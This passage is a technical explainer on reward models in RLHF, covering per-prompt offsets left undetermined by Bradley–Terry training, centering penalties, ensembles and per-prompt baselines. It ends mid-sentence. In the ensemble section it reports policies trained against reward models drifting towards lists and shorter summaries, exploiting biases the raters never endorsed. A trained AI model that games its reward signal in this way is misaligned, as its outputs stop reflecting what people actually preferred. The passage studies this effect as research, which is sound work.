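# Prompt-dependent bias in reward models trained on multiple responses to the same prompt

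## What comparisons within a prompt leave undetermined

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's response to a user's prompt. The score, written r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y, should be high when people would like the response. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network on human judgements, since nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

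Most of those judgements are comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines a preference dataset as a list of triples, each with a prompt, the response the rater chose and the one the rater rejected. The raters may be hired annotators, experts or other AI systems. Comparisons are popular because they are easier to give than grades. A rater who is unsure whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 can often say which of two answers is more accurate. By convention, the two responses in a triple answer the same prompt.

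A trained reward model has two main uses: training a policy (the language model whose behaviour the developers want to change) and selecting responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring text more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Selection changes no weights. In best-of-n, a developer samples n responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also mentions using reward models to pick examples for further training. In pooled selection, a developer does this over a whole dataset, keeping the highest-scoring responses from a pool that spans many prompts. Unlike best-of-n, this compares scores for different prompts, and the usual training method does not directly guide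 how those scores should compare.

### The loss and its blind spot

The usual method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 whose classic use is the ranking of sports teams. It turns two scores into a probability that a rater prefers the first response:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss

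L(r) = −E[ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) ],

where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and E is the average over the dataset.

Now take any function c of the prompt and add c(x) to the score of every response to x. Then

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻),

and so L(r + c) = L(r).

The constant c(x) is a prompt offset. Zhao states the result as a proposition and concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt separately. Eisenstein and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry model "underdetermined". More comparisons between responses to the same prompt would not determine the offset, because it cancels in each one.

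### Two reward models with equal loss

Suppose prompt A asks why the sky is blue and prompt B asks for a limerick about a cat. Each prompt has three responses, which the table lists in the raters' order of preference. Model 2's scores are model 1's scores plus an offset, which is 0 for prompt A and 3 for prompt B.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
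| A3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| B1 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| B2 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| B3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Across the six within-prompt comparisons, both models give reward gaps of 1, 2 and 3 for prompt A and 0.5, 1.5 and 2 for prompt B. Both therefore have an average loss of 0.215, and best-of-three returns A1 and B1 under either model.

A developer who wants the best three of all six responses keeps a different set with each model. Model 1 ranks the responses A1, B1, A2, B2, B3, A3, so the developer keeps two explanations and one limerick. Model 2 ranks B1, B2 and B3 highest, so the developer keeps all three limericks, including the one the raters liked least, and discards the best explanation.

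The usual evaluation would not distinguish the two models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that benchmarks such as RewardBench check whether a model ranks responses to the same prompt as people do, and an offset doesn't change those rankings. It also doesn't change the ideal solution of policy training, though it can affect how noisy the updates are. Calibrating on the score alone doesn't solve the problem. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a raw Bradley–Terry score has no meaning as a probability, and applications such as safety gating need an extra layer that converts scores into probabilities. But if that layer always maps a higher score to a higher probability, it would keep the order of all six responses, so under model 2 the worst limerick would still rank above the best explanation.

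### One free constant for each prompt

Any use of the Bradley–Terry model leaves some freedom of this sort in the scores, and it is usually harmless. When the items are football teams, adding 10 to every team's score changes no prediction. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses the standard fix of requiring all the scores to sum to zero. One condition is enough there because only a single constant, added to every score, is undetermined.

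Whether the scores are determined up to a single additive constant depends on which items have been compared. The comparisons form a graph in which the items are points and a line joins any two that a rater has compared. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when some set of scores reproduces the observed log odds exactly, that set is unique up to an additive constant. This result presupposes a connected graph. For estimates from actual wins and losses, the classical condition is stricter. The graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, *ResponseRank*, 2025).

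In preference data for reward models, the items are prompt–response pairs, and comparisons connect only responses to the same prompt. The graph therefore has at least as many separate pieces as there are prompts, and adding a constant to every score in one piece leaves all the compared differences unchanged. With 10,000 prompts there are at least 10,000 free constants, and requiring all scores to sum to zero removes only one of them. Kaufmann and colleagues point out the practical consequence for whole domains. If raters compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

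An obvious fix is to ask raters to compare responses to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to one prompt, and they argue on theoretical grounds that comparisons across prompts can be better for training. They focus on how much a model learns from each annotation, but such comparisons would also connect the pieces of the graph. Suppose a rater in the example above prefers A1, the best explanation, to B3, the worst limerick. A1's reward minus B3's is 2.5 under model 1 and −0.5 under model 2, so the loss on this comparison is 0.08 for model 1 and 0.97 for model 2. Such comparisons are hard for raters, though, because it is not obvious what "better" means between a good account of light scattering and a feeble limerick.

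### Why the offset is not simply zero

A prompt's free constant won't necessarily stay at zero, even if no comparison directly pushes it away. It would if each prompt had its own separate constant that started at zero, but one network with shared weights scores every prompt.

A reward model's score has to be a function of features that different prompts and responses share, because preference data are sparse and the model must also score responses that no rater has seen. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with the public "arenas" that rank chatbots using the same Bradley–Terry model. One arena had 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 matches on average. In preference data, a response typically appears in one comparison, so N responses give only N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate N separate scores.

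In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = w · h(x, y). The features can be written as h(x, y) = p(x) + q(x, y), where p(x) depends on the prompt alone and q(x, y) is the remainder. The Bradley–Terry loss compares two responses to the same prompt, so p(x) cancels and the loss depends only on w · [q(x, y⁺) − q(x, y⁻)]. This is an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The score still includes w · p(x), a prompt offset that is the same for every response to x.

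Each training step moves w along the differences between chosen and rejected responses. If p(x) is orthogonal to all of those differences, w · p(x) keeps its initial value. Otherwise, w · p(x) changes as a by-product of learning something else. For example, if raters tend to choose answers with worked code, and the feature for code is also active when the prompt contains code, then training raises the score of every response to such a prompt. A penalty on large weights would shrink the part of w that training doesn't change towards zero, but would leave much of the by-product in place. In a deep network, the features also change during training, so the two cases can't be cleanly separated, but the loss still doesn't determine the overall level of scores for a prompt.

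An offset of this kind carries real information about quality if the features that make one response to a prompt better than another also distinguish prompts whose responses are good overall. We can't tell from the algebra how often that happens.

There is good evidence that random initialisation determines what preference data leave open. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and network size, combining five random seeds for pretraining (the earlier stage in which a network learns from ordinary text) with five for the training on preferences. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest of the three sizes, it averaged 71.4 per cent (standard deviation 0.8 points) on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2 per cent (standard deviation 0.6 points) on helpful dialogue. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked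 the best of 16 fresh outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. These disagreements concern the order of responses within a prompt, not the prompt's offset. But preference data constrain that order at least weakly, whereas they do not directly constrain the offset at all.

Comparisons within a prompt only partly determine the size of the reward gap between two responses. When a pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so unrestrained fitting would send the gap to infinity. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the finite and fairly meaningful gaps of real reward models to the smoothness of neural networks, which give similar scores to similar inputs. Generalisation thus helps to set the gaps as well as the prompt-dependent bias, but only the gaps have labels to generalise from.

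### Absolute ratings

Some reward models are trained pointwise, on ratings of single responses, such as a helpfulness grade from 0 to 4 or a toxicity label. The usual pointwise loss is the squared error between score and rating. Unlike the pairwise loss, it depends on the offset.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give a decomposition that makes the contrast exact. Take n responses to one prompt with scores r_j and ratings h_j, and let e_j = r_j − h_j be the error on response j. The average squared error is then

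(1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²,

where a bar marks an average over the n responses. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves the first term as it was. The second term is the squared distance between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating, and it penalises a wrong offset directly. Suppose that raters had graded the six responses of the example with exactly the numbers in the column for model 1. Model 1 would have a loss of zero. Model 2 would have a within-prompt error of zero as well, but its mean for prompt B is 3 too high, so it would pay 9 on that prompt.

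Without the second term, the loss again leaves each prompt's offset undetermined. With two responses per prompt, the first term equals (e₁ − e₂)²/4, so a model trained only on the difference between two ratings has an offset as unconstrained as that of a model trained on preferences alone. Numerical ratings fix the offset only if the prompt's mean enters the loss.

Pointwise training determines the offset but doesn't ensure that it is correct, because it pulls the mean score for a prompt towards the mean rating, whatever produced that rating. If a generous rater graded the limericks and a strict one graded the explanations, a well-trained model will reproduce the difference between the raters. Ratings are also harder to give reliably than comparisons, which is why people adopted comparisons.

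### A parallel from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have long used a method with the same algebra, and they use it because the constant drops out. Avalos, Pouyes and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies*, worked on prescription drugs and road accidents. In one such design each driver serves as his or her own control: the researchers compare the drugs a driver took just before an accident with those the same driver took in an earlier period. The log odds of an accident for driver n in period i are

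α_n + u_in · β,

where u_in records the drugs, β is their effect, and the intercept α_n is everything about the driver that does not change between the periods, such as temperament or eyesight.

The researchers know that exactly one of the two periods ended in an accident. Given that, the probability that it was period 0 and not period 1 is

e^(α_n + u_0n·β) / (e^(α_n + u_0n·β) + e^(α_n + u_1n·β)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_0n − u_1n)·β)).

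The intercept cancels, and Avalos and colleagues note that what remains is identical to a logistic regression on differences without an intercept. It is also the Bradley–Terry probability, with the driver in place of the prompt and the two periods in place of the two responses. The intercept also cancels when each case has several controls. *Random forests for the analysis of matched case–control studies* (Schauberger, Klug and Berger, 2024) describes the intercepts as what the members of a matched group have in common. By the same reasoning, asking raters to pick the best of ten responses to a prompt does no more to determine the prompt offset than asking them to compare two.

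A study of this design can show that a drug raises the risk of an accident, but not that one driver is more dangerous than another, and epidemiologists don't use it for that purpose. Pooled selection, however, does use a Bradley–Terry reward model for the corresponding comparison, between responses to different prompts. The model's scores make this comparison possible because each one already includes some value of the intercept, which within-prompt comparisons leave undetermined.

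### Three effects that look alike

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski observe that the constant c(x), despite its notation, may come from the prompt alone or from anything that the responses to that prompt share. In both cases it cancels, as long as the responses being compared do share it. This condition distinguishes the prompt offset from prompt-template bias, which is more troublesome. Both differ from a response-only preference.

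A reward model has a prompt offset when it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. For example, it might score every answer to a chemistry question two points higher than it would if it used the same baseline for every prompt. The offset cannot change the ranking of responses to the same prompt, so it can only cause harm when someone compares scores across prompts.

Prompt-template bias is an offset tied to the prompt together with the format that its collected responses share. For example, a model may take three points off every limerick written for a limerick prompt because raters compared only limericks for that prompt. In the training data this is indistinguishable from a prompt offset. But a policy or a sampler can produce a response on the requested theme in a different format, which does not carry the same offset, so the bias can change how responses to one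 prompt are ranked. Subtracting 3 from model 1's scores for limericks under prompt B gives −0.5, −2.0 and −2.5, and leaves the average loss on the six comparisons at 0.215. A prose paragraph about a cat that scores 0.0 would then rank first of the four responses instead of last. With the opposite sign, the bias would favour limericks over any prose, which might go unnoticed for this prompt. One documented case is a reward model for creative writing that favoured one format.

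A response-only preference is the part of a score that depends on the response but not on the prompt, as when a long, courteous answer scores well even though it doesn't address the question. It can reorder the responses to one prompt, even when their formats are ordinary, because it differs between the responses that raters compare. The loss therefore depends on it. If raters tend to choose longer answers, the model will learn to score longer answers higher, and the comparisons will agree with those scores. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives a formal version of this point. Raters with limited attention fall back on defaults, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a default perfectly, and the fitted reward reverses the correct order of two responses whenever the difference in defaults outweighs the difference in what the raters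 actually considered.

A reward model can become biased towards a format such as limericks in two ways, and which is possible depends on the comparisons in its training data. If raters compared limericks with prose under the same prompt, the bias may be a response-only preference learned from their choices. If they only compared limericks with other limericks, their choices gave no direct evidence about the format, and the bias comes from the initial weights or from generalisation. Subtracting a constant from all the scores for a prompt can remove a prompt offset, but it does not change the order of the responses, so it corrects neither kind of format bias.

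## Early corrections in ranked-response training and reward model ensembles

By 2020, researchers at OpenAI were setting the zero level of their reward models by hand. They used one constant for each model, although Bradley–Terry training leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

### One constant from the reference summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Paid labellers saw a post with two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The released dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. The team built the reward model from a language model that could already write summaries. Its performance depended on the random starting weights of its output layer, so they tried three to ten seeds and kept the model that did best on validation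 data.

After training, they shifted all the scores so that the reference summaries, which the posts' own authors had written, averaged zero. With M reference summaries, the shifted score is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − (1/M) Σ r(x_m, y_m^ref).

Suppose the reference summaries of three posts score 4, 1 and −2. Subtracting their mean, 1, gives shifted scores of 3, 0 and −3. These average zero, but the first reference still scores 6 points higher than the third, even though no labeller compared the two.

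After the shift, a policy's mean score on the same posts is its mean advantage over the human-written summaries, because each post's offset enters both averages and cancels. A score of zero on a single post does not mean that the policy's summary is as good as the human one.

An appendix to the same paper compares reward model scores across posts, a comparison that offsets could distort. The team had discarded many posts because their summaries were too short, too long or otherwise unsuitable, and later used the reward model to check this decision. The discarded summaries scored more than 0.5 lower on average, which the paper equates to being about 1.6 times less likely to win a comparison. But each post has only one summary by its author, so the discarded and retained summaries belong to different posts. The gap therefore includes any difference in average offset between the two groups of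 posts. Averaging over many posts removes offsets that vary at random, but it would not remove an offset associated with short posts if, for example, people who write short posts also write short summaries.

### Six pairs, three differences

OpenAI used a similar procedure with a different labelling task to train its instruction-following model, InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36.

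These pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them all into one dataset, each response could drive K − 1 separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They instead put all the pairs from one prompt into a single batch element and averaged the loss over them:

L(x) = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where the sum runs over the pairs from prompt x. This stopped the overfitting and much improved accuracy on validation data. It also saved computation, because the network has to score each response only once. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out another effect of the averaging. A prompt with nine responses has six times as many pairs as a prompt with four, and without the averaging it would contribute more to the total loss for that reason alone.

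The extra pairs carry less information than their number suggests. Call the scores of four responses r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. The three gaps between r₁ and the others determine the remaining three:

r₂ − r₃ = (r₁ − r₃) − (r₁ − r₂)
r₂ − r₄ = (r₁ − r₄) − (r₁ − r₂)
r₃ − r₄ = (r₁ − r₄) − (r₁ − r₃)

Six pairs thus contain three independent differences, and the fourth number needed to recover the scores, their mean, is in none of them.

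The training updates lead to the same conclusion. For each pair, the gradient pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down by the same amount, σ(−gap) before averaging. The pushes on the four scores therefore sum to zero under any ranking, so the mean can move only as a side effect of updating the weights that the responses share.

K responses to a prompt give K − 1 independent differences, which leaves one constant undetermined. Ranking nine responses instead of four reduces the undetermined part from one number in four to one in nine, but every prompt still has one. InstructGPT's reward model had about 33,000 training prompts, and hence at least 33,000 undetermined constants. OpenAI noted that the loss is invariant to shifts in reward and fixed one of these constants by adding a single bias, chosen so that answers written by the labellers averaged zero.

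### Why offsets spoil an ensemble

The offset made it harder for Eisenstein and colleagues at Google to combine reward models. They wanted to score responses with an ensemble, hoping that when one model overrated a bad response, the others would not. Some ways of combining the scores are deliberately cautious, such as taking the lowest score or subtracting the standard deviation from the mean.

Suppose model 1 scores responses A and B at 2 and 0, and model 2 scores them at 0 and 1. Adding 5 to both of a model's scores leaves its preference unchanged, but it can change the ensemble's choice.

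| Offset | Minimum for A | Minimum for B | Mean for A | Mean for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 added to model 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 added to model 2 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

When the ensemble takes the minimum of the two models' scores, responses A and B tie. If 5 is added to both of model 1's scores, model 2's score is lower for each response, so the ensemble uses only model 2's scores and B wins. If 5 is added to model 2's scores instead, the ensemble uses only model 1's scores and A wins. The arbitrary constant therefore determines which model's ranking the ensemble uses.

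The median has the same weakness in larger ensembles, where the model with the middle offset can determine the ranking. Subtracting the standard deviation doesn't help either, because for two models the mean minus the population standard deviation equals the minimum. The plain mean avoids this problem because an offset in one model shifts the ensemble's score equally for every response to the prompt. In the table, A's mean score leads by 0.5 in all three rows.

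OpenAI's global shift would not have solved this, because two reward models can both have an average score of zero over a set of reference texts and still have very different offsets on a given prompt.

### The penalty on a pair's sum

The remedy was an extra term in training. Written as a loss, it is

L_reg(r) = L(r) + η E[(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²],

and Eisenstein and colleagues set η to 0.01. (Their paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective that training maximises, which would reward large sums. The term has the intended effect when it is added to a loss, as here.)

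To see what the penalty does, let m be the mean of a pair's two scores and d the gap between them. The loss for the pair is then

log(1 + e^(−d)) + 4ηm².

The first part depends only on d and the second only on m, so if the two scores could change freely, training would bring m to zero without affecting the gap. For example, scores of 5.5 and 4.0 have a mean of 4.75 and a penalty of 0.01 × 9.5², or about 0.90. Changing them to 0.75 and −0.75 keeps the gap of 1.5 and reduces the penalty to zero.

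The separation is less clean when a prompt has more than two responses, as in InstructGPT's rankings. Four scores cannot have a mean of zero in every pair unless all four are zero. Averaged over all the pairs from one prompt, the squared sum is

4m² + [2(K − 2)/(K − 1)] v,

where m is now the mean of the K scores and v is their variance. For K = 2 the second term vanishes. For K = 4 it is 4v/3, so the penalty also compresses the gaps between responses, although at η = 0.01 the effect is small.

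The two models in the earlier example with explanations and limericks both had a loss of 0.215, but the penalty separates them. Over the six pairs, the total becomes 0.32 for model 1 and 0.66 for model 2, which gave every limerick an extra 3 points. A third model with the same gaps and a mean of exactly zero for each prompt would have a lower total than either, 0.23.

This penalty is enough for an ensemble, because the members only need a common zero level for each prompt, and the average score of the collected responses works as well as any other. It is not enough for comparing responses across prompts. If the collected responses to one prompt are all excellent and those to another are all poor, the penalty pulls both sets of scores towards a mean of zero, which tends to remove a real difference in quality.

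The penalty also has a limited effect on prompt-template bias. It pulls the mean reward for limericks to zero, but no training pair includes a prose answer to the limerick prompt, so the reward gap between prose and limericks remains.

### What ensembling improved

Each ensemble combined five of the team's 25 reward models for a given task and network size. The models in a fine-tune ensemble started from the same pretrained network but used different seeds for preference training. Those in a pretrain ensemble started from five separately pretrained networks. The table gives best-of-n results for the largest networks. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model, trained on the same preferences, scored the selected response above an ordinary output of the same policy.

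| Reward used for selection | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Helpful dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Pretrain ensemble, minimum | 88.3 | 79.2 |

A judge that shares training data with the selectors may make the same mistakes, so the team repeated the test with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data. Single models again did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. The advantage of pretrain over fine-tune ensembles was significant for summaries but not for dialogue.

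These comparisons measure the effect of ensembling but don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the preference-trained models in every row had it. The mean, which doesn't need a common zero level, was usually the best aggregator or close to it. The cautious aggregators could be tested fairly only with the penalty, and they came out slightly ahead only for some of the smaller networks.

Ensembles also failed in a way that centering could not have prevented. When the team trained policies against the dialogue reward models, the share of answers containing a list rose to roughly 50 per cent for three of the five members and for the ensemble. In the preference data, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained a list. So in pairs where only one response had a list, that response won about as often as it lost, and the labels gave no clear overall evidence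 in favour of lists. The ensemble still favoured lists because most of its members shared this bias, and averaging their scores did not remove it.

A prompt offset can't explain this result, since it would raise answers with and without lists equally. The pattern also doesn't depend on an undetermined zero level. For a third task, keeping summaries true to their source, the team trained pointwise reward models on ANLI, a general dataset of text pairs labeled for whether the first text supports the second. These models have no free offset and needed no penalty. Training against them still made summaries shorter and removed numbers, and every member of the ensemble again behaved alike. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles reveal uncertainty near the decision boundary but understate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

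### Centering a whole batch

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) later used centering for a different purpose in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, to try to stop reward models from overfitting. A reward model's score is the product of its final layer's weights and a vector h that summarises the prompt and response. They found that the weights stayed nearly the same size during training, while the difference between h for the chosen response and h for the rejected one grew and became more variable. They attributed poor performance on unfamiliar data to the resulting spread in the size of h.

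Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds λ times the following term to the loss for a batch of |B| pairs:

[ (1 / 2|B|) Σ (r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) + r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)) ]².

This penalty is the square of the mean score across the whole batch, so opposite offsets from different prompts can cancel. If a batch has two prompts, and one pair of responses scores 4 and 2 while the other scores −2 and −4, the batch mean is zero and so is the penalty. The squared sum that Eisenstein and colleagues used is 36 for each pair.

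The cancellation isn't perfect over a whole training run, because each batch contains a different random mix of prompts. If the pair means have an overall average μ and a variance s² across prompts, the expected penalty is μ² + s²/|B|. With 64 pairs in a batch, the variance between prompts is divided by 64, while the square of the overall average counts in full. The term therefore corrects for prompt offsets in much the same way as OpenAI's single constant.

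The paper's stated gradient does not match its printed penalty. The paper gives a gradient for each response that is proportional to that response's score, and uses it to argue that the penalty restrains outliers. Differentiating the printed penalty instead gives a gradient that is proportional to the batch mean and identical for every response in the batch. The stated gradient belongs to a different penalty, the average of the squared scores, which would pull every score, and therefore every prompt offset, towards zero. The two penalties have very different effects on offsets, and the equations alone do not show which one produced the results.

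In tests with a synthetic judge, the regularised models agreed with the judge better than plain Bradley–Terry models did, both on unseen prompts and on responses from unseen language models. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model and compared it with a public model that another group had trained on the same data. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs, the regulariser raised accuracy on hard pairs, in which the responses differ only subtly, and lowered it on easy pairs.

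| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Hong and colleagues emphasise the gain on hard pairs, citing earlier evidence that performance on these pairs best predicts how well a trained policy performs. A policy trained on the regularised reward model, with λ = 0.001, had a win rate of 9.02 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 judges responses with a correction for length. The policy trained on the plain model had a win rate of 8.41 per cent. The regularised model's policy also wrote responses that were 39 per cent shorter on average.

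Centering probably did not produce these gains. A prompt offset does not affect accuracy on pairs, so removing one would not raise it. Two of the alternative losses in the same study also centre each pair, and more directly. One divides the gap by √(r⁺² + r⁻²), and for a given gap this ratio is largest when the two scores are opposites. The other adds −log σ(r⁺) − log σ(−r⁻), which for a given gap is smallest when the pair's mean is zero. Both did worse than plain Bradley–Terry training, which counts against the idea that a zero mean helps in itself. They are not a clean test of centering, however, because they also change the incentive to widen gaps.

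### Centering in current training software

Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty has become a standard option in open-source software. *Reward Modeling*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's TRL training library, gives the same squared sum and credits their paper. The penalty is off by default, and developers turn it on by setting a coefficient. The page recommends 0.01, the value used in the original experiments.

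A version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* from August 2026 justifies the option on the grounds that adding a constant to all rewards leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. This argument covers only a single constant shared by all prompts, which one subtraction after training could remove. The option's squared-sum term applies to each pair separately, so it also constrains the differences between prompts. A developer who expects only a harmless shift in the zero point may therefore lose any information the model had learned about which prompts have better responses.

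Defaults differ between libraries. EasyDeL, another open-source training library, has a coefficient of the same name, and its stable documentation in July 2026 listed a default of 0.1, so centering is on unless the developer changes the setting.

*BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for multimodal data, tested the squared-sum penalty at weights from 0 to 0.1, along with a correction for response length, but its final training recipe uses no regularisation.

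## Subtracting a per-prompt baseline while training a policy

In theory, a prompt offset doesn't change the optimal policy for RLHF, but it can still affect training, because the optimiser learns from a few sampled responses at a time and every score includes the offset. Most training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the scores.

### Why the best policy ignores the offset

For each prompt, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

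E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved away from it, and β sets the cost of moving. To find the best π, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β).

Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). With this substitution the objective becomes

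β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Adding an offset c(x) multiplies both the numerator of π* and every term of Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels. For example, if β is 1 and the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the best policy chooses the first response 73 per cent of the time when their scores are 1 and 0. The percentage is the same when the scores are 4 and 3.

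Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this using equivalence classes, in which two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, so they have the same Bradley–Terry loss, and they also have the same optimal policy. Preference data therefore leave only a prompt-dependent term undetermined, and that term doesn't affect the optimal policy.

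Their method, DPO, trains a policy directly on comparisons and treats β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] as its reward. This selects the one reward in each class for which Z(x) = 1, which fixes the reward's level for every prompt, although raters did not supply that level. The reward's average over the reference policy's responses is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), so this average is lowest for the prompts on which training has changed the policy most, whether or not the responses are poor.

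### What an offset does to a small sample

An optimiser cannot sum over all possible responses. The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, samples a response y, scores it, and moves the policy's weights in the direction

(r(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x),

where b is a baseline. The difference r − b is the advantage: if it is positive, the update makes the response more likely. An offset adds c(x) ∇ log π(y | x) to the update. Averaged over all responses this term is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. In a sample it usually isn't.

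For example, prompt A might have an offset of +3 and prompt B an offset of −3. Each prompt has a better response worth 1 and a worse one worth −1 before the offset is added, and the policy currently gives the two responses equal probability. The mean of all four scores is 0, while the mean is 3 for prompt A and −3 for prompt B.

| Response | Score | Advantage, one global baseline | Advantage, per-prompt mean |
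|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| A, worse | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| B, better | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| B, worse | −4 | −4 | −1 |

With the global baseline, the update makes the worse response to A more likely and the better response to B less likely. If the sample contains each response exactly once, these mistakes cancel, because A's better response gets a push of 4 and its worse one a push of only 2.

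If the sample contains only one response to A, nothing cancels. Let θ be the log odds of A's better response. When the two responses are equally likely, ∇ log π with respect to θ is 0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse, so the global baseline gives an update of +2 or −1, depending on which response the policy draws. These updates average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With a baseline of 3, the update is 0.5 in both cases. With the global baseline, it would take 225 draws to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

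How much this noise matters for language models is debatable. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that pretraining has already concentrated the policy's probability on a few likely words, so updates are less erratic than elsewhere in reinforcement learning. In their runs with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, reward rose most under the setting that reduced variance least. But the settings that did worse reduced variance by introducing bias, and the best one still subtracted a learned baseline. The result is therefore not evidence against a per-prompt baseline, which adds no bias if it does not depend on the sampled response.

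### Critics and batch statistics

PPO, the algorithm used in OpenAI's early RLHF work, gets its baseline from a critic. The critic is a second network that predicts the final score from the prompt and the text so far. It trains on the scores themselves, and the offset depends only on the prompt, so a good critic will learn the offset along with the average quality of the policy's responses. If its prediction for a prompt is 1 too low, an offset of 1 remains in the advantages.

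Critics take a lot of compute and can be hard to train. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that the critic is typically about as large as the policy, and that it must make a prediction at every word although the reward model usually scores only the last. Rafailov and colleagues also describe the critic as difficult to optimise. They mention earlier work that instead used the score of a human-written answer as the baseline, which they interpret as a single-sample estimate of the prompt-dependent term. That would be right if each response's score were compared with the score of the human answer to the same prompt, but the two OpenAI projects described earlier subtracted a single average score over all the human answers.

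Developers also normalise scores across prompts. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard PPO practice as subtracting one mean and dividing by one standard deviation, both calculated on a calibration set such as the preference data. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the mean and standard deviation from the current batch instead.

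Normalising the four scores in the example this way does not fix the problem and also weakens the useful signal. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is √10, or about 3.16, so they become 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The worse response to A still has a positive score. The gap between the better and worse responses to each prompt is now 0.63, but would have been 2 without the offsets. Most of the standard deviation comes from the offsets, so dividing by it shrinks the differences that the raters' choices determined.

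### Contrastive rewards

In March 2024, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, proposed calculating a baseline for each prompt in advance. Before reinforcement learning starts, the starting policy writes k responses to every training prompt and the reward model scores them. During PPO, the reward for a new response is

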